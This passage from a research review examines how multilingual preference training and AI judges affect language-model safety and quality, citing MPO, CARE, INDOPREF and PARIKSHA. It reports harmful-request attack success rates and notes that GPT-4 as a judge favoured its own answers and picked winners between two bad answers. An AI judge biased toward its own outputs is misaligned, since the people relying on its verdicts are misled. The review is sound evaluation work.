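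A model's answers can be correct and still sound translated. In the Norwegian project by Samuel and colleagues, native speakers found a model trained on its own answers more fluent than one trained on translated answers.

### What the model knew before preference training

The two Basque models learned from the same translated pairs, but only the one trained on more Basque text improved. This fits an earlier finding about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data to train Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. They trained and tested it in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian).

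The test consisted of requests for harmful content. The harmful rate is the share of harmful answers among answers that were either harmful or a proper refusal.

| Training | Harmful rate, well-served languages | Harmful rate, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Imitation of translated example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then RLHF with translated preference pairs | 66.0% | 78.0% |
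| Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 | 35.6% | 57.0% |

RLHF reversed much of the progress made by imitation training, and most of it in the low-resource languages. The reward model was probably the cause. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in the well-served languages but 49.4% in the low-resource ones, which is no better than chance, so the chat model could not learn from it to avoid harm in those languages.

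Shen and colleagues blame the small amount of text in these languages in Llama 2's pretraining data. Their direct test of this idea is weak. When they repeated the imitation training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Poor translation could also explain the results. The same model translated the training data, the test prompts and the answers, and translation models tend to be worst in the languages that pretraining covers least.

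The harmful rate also does not account for answers that fail to address the request, which made up about three quarters of the trained models' answers in the low-resource languages. Nonsense answers in Hausa, for example, are not useful even though they are not dangerous.

Later experiments also indicate that a model needs some command of a language before borrowed preferences can help. The evidence includes the Basque result and the small gain from Yang and colleagues' method in Swahili, their model's weakest language. But results with newer models show that Llama 2's failure did not reflect a general limit on safety training.

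### Carrying over the gap between safe and unsafe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how clearly a model separates safe answers from unsafe ones in each language by subtracting the unsafe answer's average log-probability per token from the safe answer's. In Llama 3.1 this gap was 1.58 in English, 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe answer was about five times as probable as one of the unsafe answer in English, but about 1.05 times as probable in the other two languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 9% of the English prompts and to more than half of the Bengali and Swahili ones.

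Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), uses the English gap as a target. For each translated pair, it lowers

loss = (β × gap in the target language − gap in English)² + change in the model's representation of the English prompt

Here β is only a scaling factor, and the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model. If a pair about overdoses has a gap of 1.5 in English and 0.05 in Bengali, training widens the Bengali gap until it matches the English one. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a badly translated pair can keep training the model in the wrong direction. The second term of MPO's loss keeps the model's English behaviour from drifting.

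Zhao and colleagues trained models with only 100 English safety pairs, which they translated into six languages with Google's service. They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and AdvBench-X. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model fails to refuse properly. The figures below are for Llama 3.1.

| Training | MultiJail, Bengali | MultiJail, Swahili | AdvBench-X, Bengali | AdvBench-X, Swahili |
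|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.5% | 37.8% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| DPO on translated pairs | 22.9% | 37.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| MPO | 12.4% | 10.8% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

Ordinary DPO cut the rate sharply in three of the four columns, much more than RLHF did with Llama 2. It barely changed the rate in the fourth, Swahili on MultiJail. The gains also depend on the model. For Gemma 2, a Google model that was safer to begin with, DPO raised the Bengali rate on MultiJail from 20.3% to 23.8%, while MPO lowered it to 16.5%.

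The method depends on the English target. When Zhao and colleagues replaced that target with the model's own Swahili gap, the attack success rate in Swahili rose to 81.9%. This dependence also limits the method, because there is no useful gap to transfer if the English model cannot distinguish a dangerous answer from a safe one, as when an answer recommends a toxic product by its Hausa name.

A model can score perfectly on both sets by refusing everything. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by also testing conversation, general knowledge and mathematics, where MPO changed Llama's scores little or improved them. None of these tests is designed to check whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model could have passed them all and still refused to tell a parent the correct dose of paracetamol.

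### The judges and the test prompts

Nearly all these results depend on AI judges, on prompts first written in English, or on both.

| Experiment | Judge | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, 23 languages | GPT-4 Turbo | 200 translated English prompts, chosen to avoid references to particular cultures or places |
| Hong and colleagues, reward models | Known labels for the reward models; AI judge for the chat models | Translated English tests |
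| Yang and colleagues, implicit rewards | GPT-4 | Versions of an English test in other languages |
| Paul and colleagues, Hindi | GPT-4o for open-ended answers; automatic checks for the others | Partly written in Hindi by specialists, partly translated |
| Corral and colleagues, Basque | One native speaker | 100 English prompts translated by hand |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 2 | GPT-4, reading English translations | Machine-translated harmful requests |
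| Zhao and colleagues, MPO | GPT-4o, reading English translations | Translated harmful requests |

An AI judge is most misleading when it resembles the source of the training labels. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues' starting model learned from those labels, and GPT-4 then judged the result. The rising win rates in Bengali and Thai show that the answers moved towards what GPT-4 rates highly. No Bengali or Thai speakers were asked to judge the answers, though they may well prefer them too.

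The two studies of harmful requests carry another risk because their judges read the answers in translation. This works for an answer that explains how to build a bomb, which is still dangerous when translated. Zhao and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.86 between their judging procedure and human annotators, taken from the work that introduced the procedure. But a judge can miss a mistranslated dose, as the doctor who read the translation did.

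Translated prompts also miss local harms, as Lemofouet and colleagues concluded in their review. Zhao and colleagues justify carrying over English safety behaviour by calling safety guidelines "universal principles". That is reasonable for requests about bombs, but their tests give no evidence about local harms. Prompts written in the target language can avoid this problem. Paul and colleagues had Hindi specialists write some with Indian culture in mind, but used them to test instruction following, not safety.

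None of the seven experiments compares borrowed preferences with native ones, which speakers write and judge in their own language. Hong and colleagues trained their Korean reward model on machine-translated English pairs, so its worse performance than the English model doesn't show how well a model trained on pairs made by Koreans would do. A fair test needs native judgments, such as those the CARE project collected on cultural questions.

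## Training experiments with a small amount of native judgment

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) trained models on native speakers' judgments of answers about their own culture. The dataset has about 31,700 judged answers to 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. One question is whether 40 yuan is a bad amount to put in a red gift envelope. It may be, because "four" sounds like "death" in Chinese.

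The team took most of the questions from existing datasets, including Aya, and removed those unrelated to culture. Few of the remaining questions covered social norms or everyday common sense, which people seldom write down because everyone around them already knows it. So native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more questions, using social media posts about culture shock for ideas.

Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings. The Chinese and Arabic speakers were university students who earned $18 an hour, and the Japanese speakers were graduates with experience abroad. For each question, they ranked the answers of nine language models and rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the culture. If the two Chinese speakers split the work evenly, each rated more than 7,000 answers. As a check, nine other people each rated the answers to 75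 questions, and agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.84 and 0.92. Agreement was probably higher because Guo and colleagues left out topics on which people within a culture disagree.

Chinese and Arabic had only two raters each, but none of the three languages lacks annotators the way Hausa or Tibetan does. The team could hire more students to check the ratings, and all three languages have plenty of text for models to learn from.

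### Which models improved

For each question, Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and trained four models on the pairs with DPO. They kept 150 questions per culture for testing, which left 1,513 Chinese, 757 Japanese and 644 Arabic questions for training. GPT-4o scored each new answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with one written by a person. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table gives the average score before and after training.

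| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with stronger initial cultural performance gain more, because preference training can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Their scores support only part of this: Mistral started last in every language and gained least, but Llama started third of four in every language and gained most. Qwen had less room to improve in Chinese because the scale stops at 10, but that doesn't explain why it gained less than Llama in Japanese. The results are consistent with the Basque experiment's suggestion that preference pairs hardly help models below a minimum level of knowledge,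 but they don't show that gains keep growing with the starting score.

Guo and colleagues also trained Swallow, a version of Llama 3.1 that other developers had trained further for Japanese. Training on CARE raised Swallow's score from 5.69 to 6.01 and ordinary Llama's from 2.63 to 3.11. Swallow started about three points higher than ordinary Llama, while the native preference pairs added less than half a point to either model. A developer with a weak Hausa model might therefore do better to look for Hausa text to train on before collecting preference pairs.

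### Native pairs compared with generic ones

The team also trained the same models on translated versions of UltraFeedback and of OpenOrca, another general English preference dataset. Training on CARE gave the higher score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Arabic, where UltraFeedback was ahead by 0.01. Guo and colleagues describe the generic datasets as 3 to 17 times larger than CARE. That is true for Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese versions had only about 1,700 and 2,000 pairs, little more than CARE's.

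CARE differed from the generic data in three ways: it was about culture, its questions were written in the speakers' own language or carefully translated by hand, and people had judged the answers. The test questions also came from the same collection as CARE's training questions. A model trained on any cultural questions might have beaten one trained on generic ones, regardless of who chose the better answers.

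Another of the team's comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of the human ratings. MAPO, an earlier method, makes preference pairs from a model's own answers and scores them with a translation model. Using CARE's questions but not its ratings, MAPO did better than DPO trained on the human ratings in three of the 12 combinations and worse in nine. The human ratings seem to have helped, but the two methods also trained on different answers.

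The subject of the judgments also matters. Guo and colleagues compared training Llama on pairs about the speakers' own culture with training it on the same number of pairs about foreign cultures, all in the speakers' language. In Chinese, pairs about foreign cultures raised the score on Chinese culture from 3.78 to 4.69 and pairs about Chinese culture raised it to 4.87, so most of the gain didn't require judgments about China. In Arabic, pairs about foreign cultures lowered the score from 3.30 to 2.98, while pairs about Arab culture raised it to 3.51. In both languages, an even mix scored slightly higher than either kind alone.

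### Local and global harms

CARE's questions are about cultural accuracy, while *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) is about avoiding harm. For that paper, paid native speakers wrote 7,419 prompts that could draw harmful answers from a model. The prompts were in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The writers translated each one into English without Google Translate, chose its category of harm, and labelled the harm as global or local.

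About a third of the labels were "local". One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't go to school, and a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has neglected. The label was hard to apply. The guidelines warn that many earlier submissions had got it wrong, and one example labels a question about using marijuana as local because some countries allow it.

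Aakanksha and colleagues took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had Command R+ write variations on them. Command R+ and a larger version of Aya 23 then answered, and GPT-4, rather than the native speakers, picked the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety pairs in six languages, which the team mixed with 30,000 general pairs. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO.

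On English prompts translated into the other languages, the trained model gave 54.7% fewer harmful answers than the original, and it won 71% of comparisons on ordinary requests. DPO without the imitation stage did worse on both measures. On prompts written by native speakers, harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic. In French they fell by only 32%, and answers to local prompts became more harmful.

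The team trained separate models on only global or only local safety prompts to see whether reducing one kind of harm reduced the other. The table gives the share of harmful answers after DPO. The figures for the original model are calculated from the reductions that Aakanksha and colleagues report.

| Safety prompts in training | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
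|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global prompts reduced local harm, and training on local prompts reduced global harm even more than training on global prompts did. This advantage of local prompts may not be replicated in another experiment, because it's unclear why adding global prompts to the local ones would make the result worse, and with imitation training alone the three mixtures differed by less than two points.

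The transfer probably depends on the kind of harm. A model can avoid harm from most of these prompts by recognizing and declining hostile requests, and a model that learns this from threats can apply it to insults against the Badjao. But a parent who asks about paracetamol syrup has no hostile intent, and refusing wouldn't help the child. To answer safely, the model has to know the correct dose and the spoon used to measure it.

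GPT-4 also judged the results, and Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be poorly calibrated for local examples. When native speakers judged a sample, they found 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4. After training, native speakers still found 30.5% harmful and GPT-4 found 14.4%, so the rate fell by about half by either count.

### Meta-learning across languages

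A developer who can collect only 100 Hausa pairs needs a model that learns quickly from them. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, prepare such a model with pairs from other languages. Their method starts with a trial update to the model on a small sample of, say, Spanish pairs. It tests the updated model on other Spanish pairs, then adjusts the original model so that the next trial update will work better. Training repeats this with several languages. In symbols, it looks for the parameters ω that minimise

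average over languages of L( ω − α∇L(ω) )

Here L is the preference loss for one language, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the size of the trial step. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary multilingual training, which optimizes the model's current performance in the training languages. Meta-learning instead optimizes its performance after a little more training. The same procedure works with DPO on the chat model or with the reward model in RLHF.

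Lin and colleagues simulated scarcity by using only 100 pairs in each target language from Okapi, a dataset with about 42,000 pairs per language. Okapi's prompts and answers are both translations, so the pairs aren't native preference data.

The main tests used Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, after meta-learning on four Romance languages. The win rates below are against the model before any training.

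| Target language | DPO on 100 pairs | Multilingual training first | Meta-learning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Indonesian | 49.0% | 63.6% | 76.9% |
| Kannada | 59.3% | 57.4% | 78.4% |
| Malayalam | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.0% |

These gains are large, but the untrained model used for comparison was very weak. When Lin and colleagues asked it in Romanian for three marketing strategies, it replied in English and mostly with questions, so a model could win some comparisons just by answering in the right language. With BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter model, meta-learning beat ordinary multilingual training by only 1 to 5 points in French, Catalan and Romanian, and ordinary multilingual training did better after training on 40,000 target-language pairs.

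The source languages didn't have to resemble the target. For French, meta-learning on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as meta-learning on four Romance languages. This is encouraging for Hausa, but the judge in these tests was a reward model trained on the full set of preference data. A developer with only 100 Hausa pairs couldn't train such a model, so they couldn't measure the gain the same way.

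### Confidence-weighted training

Ordinary DPO has no way to tell a clear preference from a doubtful one. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, try to correct this with a measure of the model's own confidence. They also argue that differences in log-probability aren't comparable between languages, because models split text in some languages into more tokens than in others. Their loss adds a ratio to the usual difference and does without the starting model π₀:

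loss = −log σ( β × [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] + α × log π(chosen) / log π(rejected) )

α sets the weight of the ratio, and Pokharel and colleagues use α = 2. They intend the ratio to grow when the model clearly favours the chosen answer, so that training relies more on clear preferences than on doubtful ones.

The published formula doesn't behave this way, because log-probabilities are negative. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8. If the values are swapped, so that the model ranks the answers the wrong way round, the ratio is 1.25. The added term is therefore larger when the model is wrong. The experiments may still show that the new loss works, but they don't confirm the explanation of why.

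Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. They again simulated scarcity by sampling from existing datasets. In each pair, the rejected text is a machine translation of an English sentence, and the chosen text is the same translation after a person corrected it. Every pair therefore reflects a human judgment, but nobody compared two answers to a user's question.

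On new pairs of this kind, the trained model gave the corrected translation the higher probability 16% more often on average than a model trained with DPO. The effect on chat was smaller. GPT-4 Turbo rated the trained model's answers in seven languages at an average of 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 after DPO and 7.03 before training. In German, the score fell from 7.43 to 7.07. The test had only 80 prompts per language, and none of the seven is a low-resource language.

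### Spreading a few labels with a probe

The developer could also use a few hundred judgments to label many more pairs automatically. As a language model processes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* that activations differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, even in models without preference training.

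One experiment uses up to 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a small classifier that gives each of the model's activations a weight and adds up the results. The activations are taken at the last token of each answer, from layers near the middle of the model. The probe then scores both answers in each of about 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the one with the higher score as chosen. Ordinary preference training then uses these labels.

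The main experiments used labels from English datasets, and the researchers simulated scarcity by withholding some of the labels. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the probe matched the original label 57% to 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

DPO on 50,000 labels from the probe, which was trained on 500 original labels, beat DPO on those 500 directly for four of five models. The advantage was large for the biggest model, which won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%, and negligible for Gemma 3 4B. Without the probe, DPO needed between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels to catch up, about two to five times as many. Galatolo and Beloucif claim to need 100 times fewer annotations, but that claim rests on other training methods, such as IPO, which tolerate wrong labels better than DPO.

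The bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues gives a similar figure. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, 50,000 labels are about as useful as 2,000 correct ones. But a probe's mistakes aren't random, and the probe may copy any bias in the 500 labels into all 50,000.

There is less evidence from other languages. Probes reached 65% to 69% accuracy on OpenAssistant data in seven languages, all of them well-resourced. In African languages, Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether a probe could distinguish positive from negative sentiment, which is a different task from choosing the better answer. The probe was right at least 70% of the time in most of the languages tested, but only 58% to 60% of the time in Amharic.

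They also found that chosen and rejected answers in PRISM, whose ratings come from people in many countries, produced clearly different activations in a base model trained only on text. After instruction and preference training, much of that difference was gone. A chat model trained on mainstream preferences may therefore be a worse source of activations for a probe than its base model.

### Spending a fixed number of expert hours

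If the developer can pay Hausa-speaking nurses for 40 hours in total, and each comparison takes three minutes, the nurses can make 800 judgments. None of these five projects tested how best to divide such a budget, so the argument for any plan relies mostly on arithmetic.

The nurses could judge 800 pairs once each, or 267 pairs three times each and take the majority choice. If one judgment in five is a random mistake, the 800 single labels are equivalent to 288 correct ones under the bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. A majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, but the 267 majority labels are equivalent to only 167 correct ones. For training, more prompts are therefore better than more annotators per prompt, as long as the mistakes are random.

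With no repeated pairs, though, the developer can't tell how often the nurses disagree. As a compromise, CARE had extra annotators repeat a small part of the work. If 100 of the 800 judgments repeat earlier pairs and the nurses agree on about three quarters of them, the developer can estimate the rate of agreement to within about nine percentage points. Repetition is more useful in the test set, because a single wrong label there can make a dangerous answer count as safe, and because the nurses can discuss the answers they disagree on.

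The developer also has to choose which pairs to show the nurses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about a reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that annotators pick answer A. A pair with p = 50% gives about five times as much information as a pair with p = 95%. This suggests showing the nurses the pairs on which a reward model is least certain.

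Sending nurses only the pairs on which the reward model is least certain can fail badly on safety. If the model is 95% sure that a friendly answer recommending an overdose is the better one, no nurse will see that pair. The nurses will instead get pairs of nearly identical answers, where their choices would be mostly arbitrary. A safer plan is to pick some pairs at random, some because the reward model is uncertain, and some because they mention a dose, a product or a symptom, regardless of the model's prediction. Lay Hausa speakers could do the sorting and pass on to the nurses only the answers that need medical knowledge.

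Nurses could also correct answers, as the translators did for CAPO's data, instead of comparing them. If a nurse changes "two large spoons" to "7.5 ml" and leaves the rest alone, the original and corrected answers differ only in the dose, so the reward model can't learn a preference about tone from that pair. Correcting an answer takes longer than choosing between two, and no experiment here shows whether corrections are worth the extra time.

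CARE's annotators rated about nine answers for each training pair, because only the best and worst answers were used for training. The other ratings could have supplied more pairs without more annotation time, although OpenAI found with InstructGPT that pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe improved more slowly after about 500 labels, so a developer using their method might devote the remaining annotation time to a test set.

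The number of nurses who share the 40 hours is a separate decision, and by the variance formula it matters more for questions of caution than for the safe dose. Experiments provide almost no evidence on this because larger datasets usually come from larger pools of people. CARE is a partial exception. Guo and colleagues trained models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the Chinese pairs, and the scores rose with the amount of data, but the same two people gave the ratings at every size. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to fix the number of comparisons, say at 2,000, and collect them once from two speakers and once from a hundred.

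## How well AI judges replace annotators

The developer could also use the nurses' 40 hours to check a sample of an AI judge's work. The judge, a language model or reward model, would label the Hausa pairs for DPO or score each new answer from the chat model during reinforcement learning. Whether this is safe depends on how often the judge chooses as a competent Hausa speaker would, and whether the developer could tell if it didn't.

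### A fluent model trained by a disfluent judge

The best evidence for replacing annotators with AI judges comes from Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues wanted a chat model that wrote like a native speaker. They started from NorMistral, a version of the multilingual model Mistral Nemo trained further on Norwegian text. They briefly trained it to imitate 1,000 English conversations, then used reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 translated prompts, and an AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 10. Training made an answer more probable if it scored above the average for its prompt, and less probable if it scored below.

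The judge was the chat version of Mistral Nemo, whose Norwegian is poor. For comparison, the team trained a second copy of NorMistral to imitate machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers, all master's students in computing or language technology, compared the fluency of the three models' answers to 100 prompts. Each student spent 15 to 20 hours on the resulting 300 pairs.

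Counting a tie as half a win, the model trained on its own answers won 67.5% of comparisons against the model trained on translations and 91.8% against its own judge. About a third of the comparisons between the two NorMistral models were ties, so the first model won roughly half outright and lost about one in six.

A judge that isn't fluent in Norwegian can still train a fluent model because it supplies only scores, not text for the chat model to learn from. If all eight answers are in good Norwegian, the highest-scoring one is too, however the judge scored them. Translated text did more damage than a disfluent judge. When the team translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian before the imitation stage, the finished model's score on an automatic fluency test fell from 94.2 to 91.0.

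Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. On the automatic test, the judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but every model trained with them scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.067, though with only eight judges this is still compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The narrow range of the trained models' scores is more convincing evidence that the judge's fluency had little effect, especially as the least fluent judge produced a model that scored 93.1. The automatic test seems reasonably sound, since it agreed with the students on 85.5% of the pairs where they had a clear favourite.

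### What the Norwegian judge had to know

All eight judges read Norwegian well, answering between 86% and 92% of the questions in a reading test correctly, so the experiment does not show what happens with a judge that misunderstands the language. Samuel and colleagues state that the judge need not be fluent but must understand the answers.

With each prompt, the judge also received an English reference answer from No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 examples written by people. If the reference gives a dose of 7.5 ml, even a judge with weak Norwegian may notice that an answer gives 30 ml. References would help less with a local harm, such as a poisonous product sold under a Hausa name, because English datasets are unlikely to contain an answer about it. The team did not test the judge without the references.

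NorMistral had also learned fluent Norwegian before preference training began. If the starting model writes badly, all eight answers may be bad, and the highest-scoring one is then only the least bad. A developer with a weak Hausa model would face the same problem that limited Meta's chat model in Basque.

The students rated only fluency and were instructed to ignore factual accuracy, so an answer recommending an overdose in idiomatic Norwegian would have beaten one giving the correct dose in stiff Norwegian. Safety was one of the five criteria in the judge's instructions, but the team never measured whether the trained model was safe. They report that the choice of judge seemed to affect qualities other than fluency. The experiment is good evidence that training with an AI judge can preserve a model's fluency, but it doesn't show that the judge can choose the safer answer.

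### Twelve judges on Indonesian answers

*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' choices with those of Indonesian speakers. Native speakers prepared 522 prompts in Indonesian, and five chat models answered each one. Annotators rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. The team turned the results into 4,099 preference pairs and counted how often each of 12 AI judges chose the same answer as the annotators, which would happen about 50% of the time by guessing.

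| Kind of prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Range of all 12 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 83% | 82% | 76% to 85% |
| Creative writing | 82% | 77% | 75% to 83% |
| Mathematics | 81% | 78% | 46% to 83% |
| Summarisation | 71% | 70% | 62% to 77% |
| Safety | 71% | 62% | 58% to 71% |
| Translation | 58% | 55% | 41% to 61% |
| Average of all ten kinds | 74% | 70% | 63% to 74% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge overall and tied for first on safety with a much smaller reward model. If Gemini's mistakes were random, the bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues implies that a developer would need about four times as many labels from Gemini as correct labels. A judge's accuracy can also depend on the language of its instructions. When Wiyono and colleagues translated the instructions into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini's hardly changed.

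Whether 74% agreement with the labels is poor depends on how often a second Indonesian speaker would have matched them. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so an AI judge at 74% might be about as good as another person. INDOPREF's agreement figures seem to rule this out, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, though these values are unusually high for ratings of chatbot answers.

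However, these figures compare two groups of annotators, not individuals. Wiyono and colleagues had 17 annotators in total but don't say how large each group was or how it produced its ratings. If each rating was the average of about eight people, individual differences would largely have cancelled out, and agreement between individuals of about 0.78 on relevance and 0.44 on fluency could produce the published figures. If one person from each group rated each answer, the figures would describe individuals, and the AI judges would be well below human agreement.

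All 12 judges did worse on safety than on average. The percentages fit a set of 195 safety pairs, which puts the margin of error for the best judges at six points or more, but a shortfall in every judge is unlikely to be chance. The annotators' instructions may explain part of it. The scoring guide for safety prompts gives 2 points out of 5 to a refusal with a brief reason, and 3 points to an answer that briefly does what the user asked without explaining why the request is problematic, so an AI judge that preferred the refusal could be marked wrong. The safety column measures how well the judges predict this particular guide, which is mostly about how a model explains itself, and is weak evidence of whether they can recognise dangerous content.

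### Speakers and GPT-4 in ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement among native speakers and between native speakers and an AI judge. For each of ten Indian languages, native speakers wrote 20 prompts: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. The team collected answers from 30 chat models. Workers from Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, compared the answers in pairs and also rated them one at a time. Three native speakers judged every item, making about 90,000 judgments in total, and GPT-4 judged the same items.

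| Task | Prompts | Kappa between speakers | Kappa between speakers and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Comparing two answers | Local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Rating one answer | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Rating one answer | Local culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On pairs of answers about health and finance, GPT-4 agreed with the speakers almost as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the team measured it against the three speakers' combined verdict, which is steadier than any one person's. GPT-4 did worse on cultural questions, and much worse when it had to rate a single answer. These results are averages, and agreement varied by language. In Hindi and Kannada, GPT-4 agreed with speakers on pairs at least as well as they agreed among themselves, but in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi its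 agreement with them was very low.

A judge can be unreliable on individual answers and still rank models fairly well, because some of its mistakes cancel out. For pairwise comparisons, the average Kendall's tau between GPT-4's ranking of the models and the speakers' ranking was 0.76, where 1 means the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.66 in Bengali to 0.85 in Gujarati. This may be good enough to choose between two finished models, but preference training uses the individual labels, so it needs a judge that is right about individual answers.

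GPT-4 was weakest when both answers were bad. When speakers had found invented claims in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for speakers. Watts and colleagues also saw it choose between two gibberish answers. Such a judge would probably also pick a winner if both answers recommended an overdose. They also found that a confidently stated falsehood easily misled GPT-4.

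GPT-4 also favoured its own answers, ranking itself an average of 1.4 places higher among the chat models than the speakers did. In a language that only a few models can handle, a developer may have to use closely related models to write and judge the answers, which Samuel and colleagues did on purpose.

### Harm compared with quality

PARIKSHA has no agreement figures for harm. Watts and colleagues tested the models on toxic Hindi prompts from RTP-LX, but only GPT-4 judged the results, because the team did not want to expose workers to toxic text. As a result, no Hindi speaker checked GPT-4's judgments on harm, where mistakes matter most.

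Translated tests provide some evidence on safety. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench, the English test that Hong and colleagues also used, into 23 languages and kept the English labels. They tested 25 AI judges of three types. Chat models instructed to compare the answers scored an average of 3% lower in the other languages than in English. Reward models with a scoring layer and DPO-trained models used as reward models each scored more than 8% lower.

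Among the ten best judges, accuracy on safety was about 6 points lower than in English. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell by about as much, but accuracy on reasoning fell by only about 2 points. On safety, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3 points, two of the smaller models lost more than 11, and one of Meta's Llama models did slightly better than in English. Translation errors explain part of the loss, since a better translation system raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The 23 languages include Hindi and Indonesian but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

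Gureja and colleagues also measured how often a judge changed its choice when the same pair appeared in another language. Most changes were in ordinary chat, with fewer in safety and reasoning, where the right answer is clearer. For example, choosing a refusal over bomb-making instructions is easy in any language. INDOPREF's safety prompts came from Indonesians and had a less obvious scoring guide, which may be why judges did worse on them than average.

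Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the answers, to check whether the English labels still held after translation. The speakers agreed with 80% to 87% of the labels at first, and with 94% to 98% after the team filtered and refined the data. Most of the disagreements were on safety pairs, where a speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team treated these choices as annotation errors and discussed them with the speakers. That makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether judges follow a policy of refusing, but a developer who always sides with the English label won't find out whether speakers want a different policy.

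None of these studies compared an AI judge with native experts on whether an answer was dangerous. The closest comparison is from Aakanksha and colleagues, where native speakers found nearly twice as many harmful answers in a sample as GPT-4 did.

### The same answer in another language

Researchers can test part of a judge's reliability without native annotators by showing it the same answer in several languages. If the verdict changes with the language, at least one verdict is wrong. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges this way in 25 languages, on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. They treated each language version of a judge as a separate annotator and found an average kappa of about 0.3, with particularly low consistency in low-resource languages. Neither a larger model nor extra multilingual training reliably improved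 consistency.

The kappa understates the judges' consistency because every answer in the test was correct. On a reading task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance, and the kappa implies that they actually matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a summarisation task where it accepted only 66% of the answers. Its verdicts in two languages matched about 79% of the time, so they differed more often than GPT-3.5's did, despite the higher kappa.

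A test that contains only correct answers also can't show whether a judge would reject a wrong one. A judge that accepted every answer would score 100% for accuracy and never contradict itself, but it would accept an answer that recommended an overdose.

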